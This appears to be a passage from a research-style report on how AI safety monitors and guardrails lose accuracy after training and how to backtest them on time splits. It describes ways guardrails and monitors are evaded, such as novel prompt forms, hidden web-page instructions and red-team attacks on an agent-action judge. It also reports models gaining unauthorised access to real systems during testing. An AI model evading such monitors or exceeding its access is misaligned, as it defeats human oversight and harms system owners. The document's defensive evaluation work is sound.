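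| Model, at a high reasoning setting | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The models often failed to apply rules they knew, so missing knowledge was not the main cause. On separate questions, they identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time and scored above 80% on the rules about when each version applies. Newer models did better but did not close the gap. On old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 0.41 and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 0.32. More reasoning did not reliably help, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 at its low setting and 0.33 at its maximum.

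Half of Huang and colleagues' cases fell under the old law. The share may be much smaller in ordinary work, where a preference for the new law would then lower average accuracy less but still lead to errors for people whose disputes began before 2021.

The German evidence for a general preference for newer law is weaker. Prior and colleagues also asked about events governed by earlier versions of the law, such as a blood test that a police officer ordered in March 2017, five months before police could do so without a judge's approval. ChatGPT-5.2 got half of the outcomes right and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third. But the models did significantly better on more recent events only when they used web search. The researchers call their evidence for recency bias mixed.

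Retraining a supervisor on current law would therefore fix the tenant's case but might not help with the blood test. Likewise, someone auditing the company's use of HAWK in December needs a judge that can tell February's approval was right at the time.

### Documents that are wrong or incomplete

If a supervisor's memory of the rules can't be trusted, an operator can give it the rules. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Bangladesh's customs rules, using 644 official documents issued between 1969 and 2025. In one of its eight tasks, which resembles a supervisor's work, the model reads a statement about a rule and decides whether someone has altered it.

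GPT-5.2 flagged 92% of the altered statements from memory, but its accuracy on all statements was only 59%, which implies that it also flagged about three-quarters of the accurate ones. When given the right documents, it flagged 95% of the altered statements and roughly a third of the accurate ones, so the documents helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Even with the right documents, the best model averaged only 68.5% across all eight tasks.

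The models did much worse when the prompt also contained text stating the wrong version of a rule. No model answered more than 28% of these questions correctly, even when given the right documents. These results suggest that the misleading text in the prompt caused the errors, although the paper's abstract attributes models' errors to their preferring their own memory to the official text.

GPT-4o had ignored references it believed to be false, whereas these models accepted wrong text about customs duties. The difference may come from how firmly each model held its original answer. Few models will remember a particular Bangladeshi tariff well enough to doubt a confident false statement about it. A supervisor might therefore resist a true correction to a well-known fact but accept a false correction to an obscure rule.

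Judges can also trust a record too much when its only fault is that an entry is missing. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave four judges answers that cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the cited standard and its replacement. With a correct record of replacements, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have done. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the outdated standards as still in force.

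| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges could usually work out the right answer, but the record led most of them to abandon it. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. The judges then also raised more false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. Shah and colleagues tested only one kind of document, and the counts are small, but drops from 23 to 1 and from 13 to 0 are too large to attribute to chance.

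Official records can lag behind events, as NIST's list did on the day HAWK was withdrawn. If the company had given its judge that list as the authority, a current document from the right agency would have supported the wrong answer.

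## Do supervisors recognise harmful tactics and content that appeared after their training?

People who misuse AI systems choose tactics because the existing guardrail misses them, whereas changes in the law aren't designed to confuse AI judges. Guardrails still catch much of what is new to them. How much they catch depends on whether people are asking for something new or asking in a new way, and on how hard they are trying to evade the guardrail.

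### Why new tactics are not a random sample

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a forbidden request, and a guardrail catches 950 of them. Testers who draw wordings at random will measure a catch rate of about 95%. But people whose requests fail will try other wordings, and those who succeed may tell others what worked. If 30% of later requests use one of the 50 wordings that get through, the catch rate falls to 70%, although the guardrail has not changed.

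*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models an attacker who chooses the harmful cases while normal use stays random. Under that assumption, the false-alarm rate measured when validating a guardrail can stay accurate while the measured catch rate becomes far too high.

Deploying a classifier can prompt people to alter the data it judges. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) notes that the altered data no longer match what the classifier was trained on. This has long happened with spam filters. According to *"In vivo" spam filtering*, early spam had such predictable subject lines that simple filters could discard it, and senders later began distorting their text.

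### Unfamiliar content and unfamiliar form

Guardrails seem to handle unfamiliar content fairly well when its form is familiar. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail trained without any examples of four randomly chosen risk topics. It still recognised prompts on those topics as unsafe. The underlying language model had presumably been trained on text about them, so they were probably less unfamiliar to it than a newly invented crime would be.

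Unfamiliar form causes more trouble. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, Meta's widely used guardrail, on 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The guardrail blocked 72% of them. When the same requests were put into three forms unlike ordinary English prose, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. These forms were unfamiliar to the guardrail but not necessarily newer than it, because all three came from earlier research.

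Ordinary changes in language have a milder effect. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that kept the meaning and had not been chosen to fool a classifier. GPT-4o changed its verdict on whether the sentence was hateful in 9.4% of cases, and six of the 20 models tested did so in more than 10%.

Sometimes the operator's policy changes while the content and form stay the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image guardrails follow the policy in their instructions, using images that one policy allows and another forbids. Six existing guardrails averaged 47–53% accuracy, which is about chance. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% on the kinds of policy it was trained on, but 69.9% on policies held out of training. On the held-out policies, Gemini 3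 Flash, a general model without this training, scored 78.3%, and people scored 90%. So training on written policies helped a great deal, but part of the skill was specific to the policies in the training data.

### Guardrails on unpublished prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) also found large drops in accuracy on new prompts. It tested ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

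These accuracy figures combine how often a guardrail caught harmful prompts with how often it allowed harmless ones. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, an apparent drop of 31 points with no change in its behaviour. The last two columns below estimate the share of harmful prompts each guardrail caught, based on Young's published accuracies. The ranges account for not knowing how each guardrail did on the 10 harmless new prompts.

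| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
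| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 21% | 19–27% |

The three best guardrails did far worse on the new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. These estimates do not support Young's conclusion that all the models got substantially worse on new prompts.

Three explanations could account for the top guardrails' losses. The guardrails may have overfitted, learning the style of public test prompts instead of what makes a request harmful. Their training data may have included the public prompts, some of which had circulated since 2022. Or the new prompts may be harder, since Young wrote them to look legitimate, in styles expected to succeed. Some could plausibly have come from honest users, so their correct labels are debatable.

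If the new prompts were harder for every guardrail, the detection rates of the bottom three should have fallen further than they did. That favours the first two explanations, though a guardrail that catches only a fifth of the public prompts can't fall much further. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that the training data contained the test prompts. Fresh prompts written in the old public style could test this, because guardrails would do worse on them than on the public prompts if they had memorised the public prompts, but not if they had learned only the style.

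In this comparison, "novel" means unpublished. There is no evidence that the new prompts use tactics that appeared after the guardrails' training, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly guardrails become outdated. The comparison also uses only 145 new prompts, which gives a margin of error of about eight points.

A small drop in performance on new prompts seems like a poor reason to choose a guardrail, although Young suggests that organisations expecting new attacks might do better with one of those that dropped least. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, one of these guardrails, caught about as many new harmful prompts as its sibling, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, but far fewer of the public ones. It blocked about half of all the harmful prompts, allowed 12.5%, and gave no usable verdict on the rest, which were more than a third. Sometimes it answered the harmful request instead of classifying it.

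A newer version of a guardrail does not always catch more violations than an older one. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on examples generated from more than 150 real policy documents. On private social media messages, Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 (the 8-billion-parameter model) and Llama Guard 4 caught 36%, 49% and 55% of violations, respectively. On violations of the EU's data protection law, they caught 60%, 25% and 3%. Meta may not have meant the later versions to cover data protection, but an operator who relied on version 2 for that would have lost nearly all of this protection by upgrading to version 4.

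### A guardrail that learns from unusual prompts

Yang and colleagues also built AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail meant to detect unfamiliar prompts and learn from them. It is a small language model with 137 million parameters. It measures how far its internal representation of each prompt is from those of typical safe and typical unsafe training prompts, adjusting for how much ordinary prompts vary. If the prompt is further from both than about 99% of the training prompts were, AdaptiveGuard flags it as out-of-distribution. It then uses that prompt to update a small set of added parameters without changing the original weights.

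The researchers tested it on 1,050 harmful prompts in ten unusual forms and 954 ordinary ones. It flagged 95.5% of the unusual prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. They then updated the guardrail one prompt at a time and measured how many held-out prompts of the same form it blocked. It typically reached its best performance after two updates, against four for Llama Guard given the same treatment, though the hardest form took 38. It also kept an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure.)

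AdaptiveGuard adapts impressively fast, but the test left out unusual prompts that are harmless, the cases most likely to cause trouble. Every prompt used for an update was harmful, so AdaptiveGuard could have succeeded by learning that anything strange is unsafe. The check for side effects used only ordinary prompts and would not have revealed this. In real use, unusual prompts also come from programmers, people writing in other languages and people who type badly. Somebody has to decide which of these prompts are harmful before the guardrail learns from them.

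False alarms would also be a bigger problem in real use. The published figures imply that AdaptiveGuard flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 used a new tactic, AdaptiveGuard would raise roughly 36 false alarms for every correct one.

The opposite failure occurs when a new threat looks ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail updated in production, reports that AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged several new kinds of ordinary-looking threat, so AdaptiveGuard never learned them.

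### Content moderation over months and years

Content moderation offers better evidence about the effect of time because posts and comments are dated. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, used 256,173 reader comments from a large German newspaper, each of which a professional moderator had accepted or rejected. They trained one classifier on comments from November 2018 until the test period began in November 2019. They trained another on an equal number of comments from the whole period, including the test months, and tested both on comments that were in neither training set.

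| Test month | F1, trained on earlier comments only | F1, trained on the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The first classifier lost 18 points in seven months, but the second lost 12, so the later comments were probably harder to judge anyway. The gap between the two is a better measure of the effect of outdated training. It grew from 4 points to 10, mostly between January and March, when COVID-19 brought many new words into the news. Even this gap may understate the effect, because two-thirds of the second classifier's training comments also predated the test period.

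In a further test, classifiers trained on later comments lost little or no performance on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest this is because news vocabulary accumulates, so recent comments still contain the older words. They also cite a study by Florio and colleagues of Italian tweets, in which two classifiers' F1 scores fell by 23 and 28 points over six months.

These were mostly simple classifiers that counted words, and larger language models may stay accurate for longer. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, but its training data ran to October 2023, so the drop doesn't show how it handles posts newer than its training.

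Most of the fall in F1 probably comes from the smaller share of hateful posts in the newer sample. One small model in the study apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the 2017 sample to about 29% of the 2022 sample. This kind of label shift lowers F1 even if the classifier is just as good. The published scores also imply that GPT-4o caught roughly 80% of hateful posts in both years and raised somewhat more false alarms in 2022.

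In the study, models that ranked high on standard hate speech benchmarks did not tend to rank high on the dated posts. The correlations were slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An operator who picks a moderation model by its benchmark rank may therefore gain little on posts from a particular year.

Some classifiers perform well even when a major new event occurs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*Yesterday's News*, 2024) collected 4.2 million news articles from 2017 to 2022 and trained classifiers to distinguish articles by reliable publishers from articles by unreliable ones. They scored the classifiers using a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

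| What the classifier had not seen in training | Score on familiar articles | Score on unfamiliar articles |
|---|---|---|
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| All articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable sites that imitate reliable ones | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

COVID-19 didn't reduce this classifier's performance, although it had badly hurt the newspaper's classifier. The newspaper's readers wrote about the pandemic in new words, whereas publishers seem to have covered it much as they covered everything else. This classifier did far worse on sites that imitate reliable publishers, so, as with the guardrails, a deceptive form hurt performance more than a new subject did. However, the labels describe publishers, not individual articles, so a high score doesn't mean that the classifier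 could spot a false claim about the virus.

Other studies differ on how quickly misinformation classifiers lose accuracy. *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) tracked four classifiers week by week for half a year. Two got noticeably worse in the first few weeks, but all four were fairly stable from week 5 to week 25. In *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* (2022), classifiers of COVID-19 misinformation declined towards random guessing. An operator therefore can't assume that a classifier that is still accurate after its first two months will stay accurate.

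### AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images show the steadiest decline as image generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. Half were AI-generated and half were real photographs with misleading captions. The table gives the share of AI-generated images that four of the detectors caught.

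| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False alarms on real photographs stayed roughly level, as expected when only the harmful cases change. An operator who watched only for complaints about wrongly blocked photographs would have noticed no change.

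The general models declined less than these two specialised ones. But Gemma 3 helped label the images, which may have raised its score. The test includes only images that a user had noticed and written a correction for, so the detectors may miss even more of the convincing fakes.

### Jailbreaks in date order

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how well a detector catches jailbreaks newer than its training data. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The researchers collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, trained the detector on the first month, and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They compare this to the drift that security researchers have found in malware classifiers.

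A miss rate of 5.5% is small compared with Young's results, but the test was easy. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 distinct texts, each combined with different harmful requests and sampled according to its popularity on a website, so later months partly repeated earlier ones. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. They mostly measured changes in which jailbreaks were popular, and a detector would probably get worse faster if people were actively trying to defeat it.

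Under these conditions, the detector stayed accurate by labelling each week's new prompts itself and retraining on those labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 95.8% for the detector trained only on the first month. Retraining on correct human labels did no better. But a detector can learn from its own labels only if they are mostly right, and Piet and colleagues expect the method to fail when a completely new technique appears.

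For that case they built a second monitor, which ignores how a prompt is worded and tests whether the prompt makes a model answer other requests known to be harmful. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector had missed. Attackers can keep changing their wording, but a jailbreak is useful to them only if it makes a model misbehave. The monitor still relies on another guardrail to recognise harmful answers, so it could miss harms that guardrail doesn't detect.

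## How is a supervisor backtested on a time split, and what does the score measure?

Piet and colleagues trained their jailbreak detector on one month of prompts and tested it on the rest of the year. This is a time-split backtest, in which everything used to build a supervisor predates a chosen date and every test case comes after it. It lets researchers estimate how a supervisor's performance will change over time without waiting for new data.

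The company in the HAWK example could have run one in February 2026, before its engineers stopped reading the judge's approvals:

1. **Fix a date**, say 1 February 2025. The model underneath the judge needs a training cutoff some months earlier, because stated cutoffs are unreliable.
2. **Build the judge as if it were that day.** The prompt, the sample verdicts and the threshold can use only material from before the date. An engineer who adjusts the threshold after looking at later cases has spoiled the test.
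3. **Collect later cases**, here the software changes submitted from February 2025 to January 2026.
4. **Label them with what people know now.** Where the public evidence at the time pointed the other way, as it did for HAWK in early July, the engineers record both answers.
5. **Score each month separately.** A judge that slips steadily from 95% in the first month to 73% in the twelfth averages 84%, which is a poor guide to its accuracy in month thirteen.

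The engineers also need to control the date stated in the judge's instructions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that changing this date to another plausible one caused up to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks to fail. The instructions for each case should therefore state the date the case arose.

The result describes a judge from January 2025, but the company uses a judge that runs on a newer model. The backtest helps only if the accuracy of judges built in the same way changes similarly over time. The company can check this by repeating the test from several starting dates.

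### What malware researchers learned

Most experience with time splits comes from malware detection, where researchers have large collections of dated programs. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, retested published detectors on 129,728 Android apps. They trained on apps from 2014, tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, and set three constraints:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
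- The harmless and malicious apps in each test month must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can succeed by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by which Android functions they use.
- The share of malware in the test must match real use, which they put at about 10%.

The table shows F1 scores for two detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, with 10% malware throughout.

| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
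|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three constraints met | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split inflates the score because malware comes in families of close variants. Some members of nearly every family end up in the training data, but in real use new families keep appearing.

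MaMaDroid's original paper reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 on a test set that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on a random split and 0.96 on a time split. At that ratio, a detector that labeled every app malicious would score 0.95. The time split revealed MaMaDroid's weaker performance on newer apps only when the share of malware was realistic.

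Age may not explain the whole drop from 0.91 to 0.58. The random split also gave DREBIN about twice as many training apps, which usually helps. A fairer comparison would use equal amounts of training data, as Justen and colleagues did.

### Area Under Time

To compare detectors that age at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced Area Under Time (AUT). If f₁ to f_N are the scores in N successive months,

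AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

AUT is the average of the mean scores for each pair of neighbouring months. Monthly scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 give an AUT of (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65)/3 = 0.75. A detector with a perfect score every month would get 1.

Over 24 months, AUT for the F1 score was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a third detector, a deep neural network that used the same information about each app as DREBIN. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by the best scores in the original papers, and DREBIN and the network would have been about level on random splits. On the time split, DREBIN still beat the network for the first few months, so an operator planning to retrain every quarter might reasonably have preferred DREBIN. Over the two years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones.

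AUT is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. Scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 also give 0.75, and so do 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60. AUT also depends on the length of the test, since the first two months of the falling series alone would give 0.85. A competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) awarded first place to the detector with the highest AUT over four rounds of apps from 2020 to 2022. When choosing a supervisor to use next month, it helps to look at the last scores in the series as well.

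### Labels, and drops that have other causes

Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew on. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, because disputed apps are probably the hardest to classify. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, so the researchers used no apps from after 2016. Any backtest that relies on slow labels similarly leaves out the most recent tactics.

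Later studies also found that Android malware detectors perform worse on newer apps. *Moirae* (2026) reports that one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.5% accurate on apps from 2017 but 61.5% on apps from 2021. The paper's own system, a group of AI agents with no special training on malware, stayed between 87% and 92%. Because that system dates from 2026, its models had probably trained on text from after 2021, which makes the comparison unfair to the older detector. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found a clear decline as the gap between training and testing grew. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which extended the original study, found weaker drift in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware.

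A supervisor sometimes scores higher on material newer than its training. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tested how well a language model released in 2024 could pick out the main results of mathematics papers. The model scored 0.674 on older papers and 0.702 on papers posted from November 2025 to August 2026. A statistical method also did better on the recent papers, and the study traced that method's gain to more complete source files. These files may have helped the language model as well.

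### Clymer's withheld-research tests

Malware detectors take little compute to train, so researchers can easily build one from 2014 data. This is much harder with a frontier language model. Clymer proposes removing AI safety research from 2024 from a model's training data, then asking the model to make progress in the field. If it reached many of the same results much faster than people did, that would be evidence that it can handle long research projects. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, the withheld period runs from 2020 to 2025. Clymer also suggests a longer task, such as making three years of progress in string theory from 2021 data. Developers would get the agents to attempt sabotage during the task and see whether the safeguards held.

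Clymer expects such tests to be so expensive that developers could run only a few. The developer would have to train a new model from scratch, after removing the withheld papers and every later text that repeats their findings. The research itself would cost money too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent $3,000 of model usage for six days' work on one question. At that rate, three years of continuous work by a single agent would cost about $550,000 before paying for any experiments, and a research field is much larger than one agent. (The agents in the study spent less than half their budget, so this may be too high per agent.)

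No developer seems to have published a test that removed a whole year of safety research from a frontier model's training data. Researchers have tried several cheaper versions:

- **Withholding the findings from the agents, but not from the training data.** Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of agents the research questions of three recent conference papers and no internet access. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, similarly withheld the proposed methods of five papers.
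- **Supplying only the earlier literature.** Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, gave models the works that a paper cites and asked for its central idea. Their best system found it 36% of the time.
- **Using unpublished work.** Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from two papers that were not yet public, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors firmly rejected both papers.
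- **Using an older model.** *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes two models whose training data end before the 2026 papers that serve as its reference. This costs very little, but the result applies to the older model.

Du and Chung's result is the most encouraging, but the agents did best on the oldest paper, which they may have read in training. They recovered 76% of that paper's findings. Other research systems using the same models recovered only 6–19%, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

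Developers might also learn from small models. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld individual skills from models of chess, molecules and text, and used smaller models to predict how long larger ones would take to acquire those skills. Nobody has shown that this works for research ability. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a trained model forget a result, along with anything that would reveal it, and testing whether the model can derive the result again. If the model forgot thoroughly, this would avoid retraining from scratch.

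All these tests measure whether a model can produce research, but a supervisor has to judge it. A developer who had paid for a model trained without 2024's research could also show it proposals from that year, including ones that later failed, and ask it which would succeed. This would add little to the cost and be a much closer test of supervision.

### A backtest for a judge of agent actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI judge allows or blocks the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. This evaluation shows what a time-split test would need, though Anthropic did not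 design it as one.

The operator should sample from everything the agents did after the split date, including actions that never reached the judge. Auto mode, for example, lets the agent edit files inside a project without review. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic did, largely because of such edits. A random sample is enough to measure false alarms, but it will contain few dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records to find them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). So the operator should also include every action that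 later turned out badly, and count these actions separately from the random sample.

If there are still too few faulty records, the operator can add faults to real ones. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with 416 records of medical agents and compared each faulty record with its correct counterpart. This comparison reveals judges that flag many records whether or not they are faulty. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't pick out errors that left the answer unchanged.

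Later events, such as a restored backup, a cancelled password or a published security warning, make better labels than opinions do. Where there is no such event, two people should label the case without seeing the judge's verdict. They will often disagree. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same safety label to only 128 of 160 records of agents' actions. If people disagree on a fifth of the cases, a three-point fall in a judge's accuracy may mean very little.

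**Separate scores.** Each kind of change needs its own cases and its own score.

| What changed after the split date | Example of a case | Source of the later label |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules | Installing a software package that later proved malicious | Dated security warnings |
| The agents | Actions by a model released after the date | Reversals and incident reports |
| The tasks | Managing cloud servers, which agents did not do before | Incident reports and expert review |
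| Tactics | A new way of hiding instructions in a web page | Whether the action carried out the hidden instructions |
| Standards | An action the company has since forbidden | The policy in force on the day of the action |

The operator should assign cases to these groups before seeing any verdicts, and keep a sixth group in which nothing relevant changed. Running the same cases through a second judge built on current material helps to separate the effect of the first judge's ageing from the effect of harder cases, as it did in the Shelf Life study.

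**The number of cases.** *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) works through the standard formula for sample size. For a margin of error w at 95% confidence, a test needs 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w² independent cases, where p is the expected accuracy. The cautious choice is p = 0.5, which gives the largest number. About 100 cases then give a margin of ten points, and 400 give five. (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars are unreliable below a few hundred cases, so small groups need other methods.)

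New cases are rarely independent, because many are variants of the same tactic. If each tactic supplies m cases, the effective number of cases is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results are within a tactic. At ρ = 1, ten variants give no more information than one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ at 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same project. Nobody knows the value for agents' actions, so the table gives the margin for 400 dangerous actions at both measured values.

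| Where the 400 actions come from | Margin if ρ = 0.04 | Margin if ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tactics, 10 actions each | ±5.7 points | ±13.6 points |
| 200 tactics, 2 actions each | ±5.0 points | ±6.5 points |
| 400 tactics, 1 action each | ±4.9 points | ±4.9 points |

A reasonable target is therefore 400 dangerous actions from at least 200 sources for each kind of change, plus 400 harmless but unusual actions, which the test of AdaptiveGuard lacked. Even this is too few for monthly scores. If the operator splits the 400 dangerous actions into an early half and a late half, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about ten points, so the test could easily miss a five-point decline. Few companies will have this much material. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses two public sets of labelled agent records, which contain 1,476 and 571 records in total.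 Operators would probably have to pool their incidents to get a useful answer.

### How far a decay curve can be extended

Extrapolating from monthly scores can be badly misleading. On the newspaper comments, Justen and colleagues' outdated classifier almost caught up with the newer one between November and January, so an analyst extending that trend would have concluded that ageing was no longer a problem. Then the pandemic reached the news, and by March the gap was three times as wide as in November.

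Changes in facts and rules are often abrupt too. A judge's accuracy on HAWK would have been perfect in every month up to June and zero in August, and no curve fitted to the first half of the year would have predicted the fall. Backtests from many starting dates help a little, because the operator can report the worst six months instead of the average. But if none of the test periods included an abrupt change, even the worst result won't show the effect of one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly warns that the company's future incidents may involve different behaviour and causes from past ones.

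A backtest doesn't include tactics invented in response to the supervisor. People writing malware in 2015 were trying to get past that year's antivirus products, and probably few of them were thinking about DREBIN, so its score of 0.58 shows how well it performed over time when hardly anyone was attacking it. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as a worst case of drift. An AI judge that controls what millions of agents may do would attract much more attention from attackers than DREBIN did.

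Operators can test for this only by having people attack the supervisor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two such exercises. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks on the auto-mode judge, and Anthropic strengthened the judge after seeing some of them. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened judge caught about half of the ones it had previously missed. In the other exercise, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, and the attacks almost never worked on the newer models even with auto mode off. Apollo's exercise is therefore better evidence about the judge, although it lasted only two weeks and real attackers can keep trying for as long as the judge is in use.

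## Can a backtest be trusted when the model may already know what happened?

Suppose the company backtests a newer judge, whose training data runs to October 2026, on software changes from the summer. The company tells it that today is 1 August, and it rejects the change that uses HAWK-512. The verdict is right, but the judge may have learned from its training data that the designers withdrew the scheme. In real use it will face events that aren't in its training data, so this score is a poor guide to how well it will do. This problem, in which information from after the split date reaches the model and inflates its backtest score, is called leakage.

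Operators can keep a model from already knowing the outcomes by testing it only on cases from after its training ended. A new model has few such cases, so operators are tempted to include older ones. Even with later cases, the model may find the outcomes if it can search the web.

### How later information gets in

The first route is the text a model reads in pretraining, the long initial phase of its training. That text sometimes includes the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that models fresh from pretraining reproduced complete benchmark questions, along with reference answers that the testers had not shown them. Ordinary news can also influence a judge's verdict. A judge that has read a dozen articles about HAWK's troubles will be suspicious of HAWK, even if none of them mentions the company's rule.

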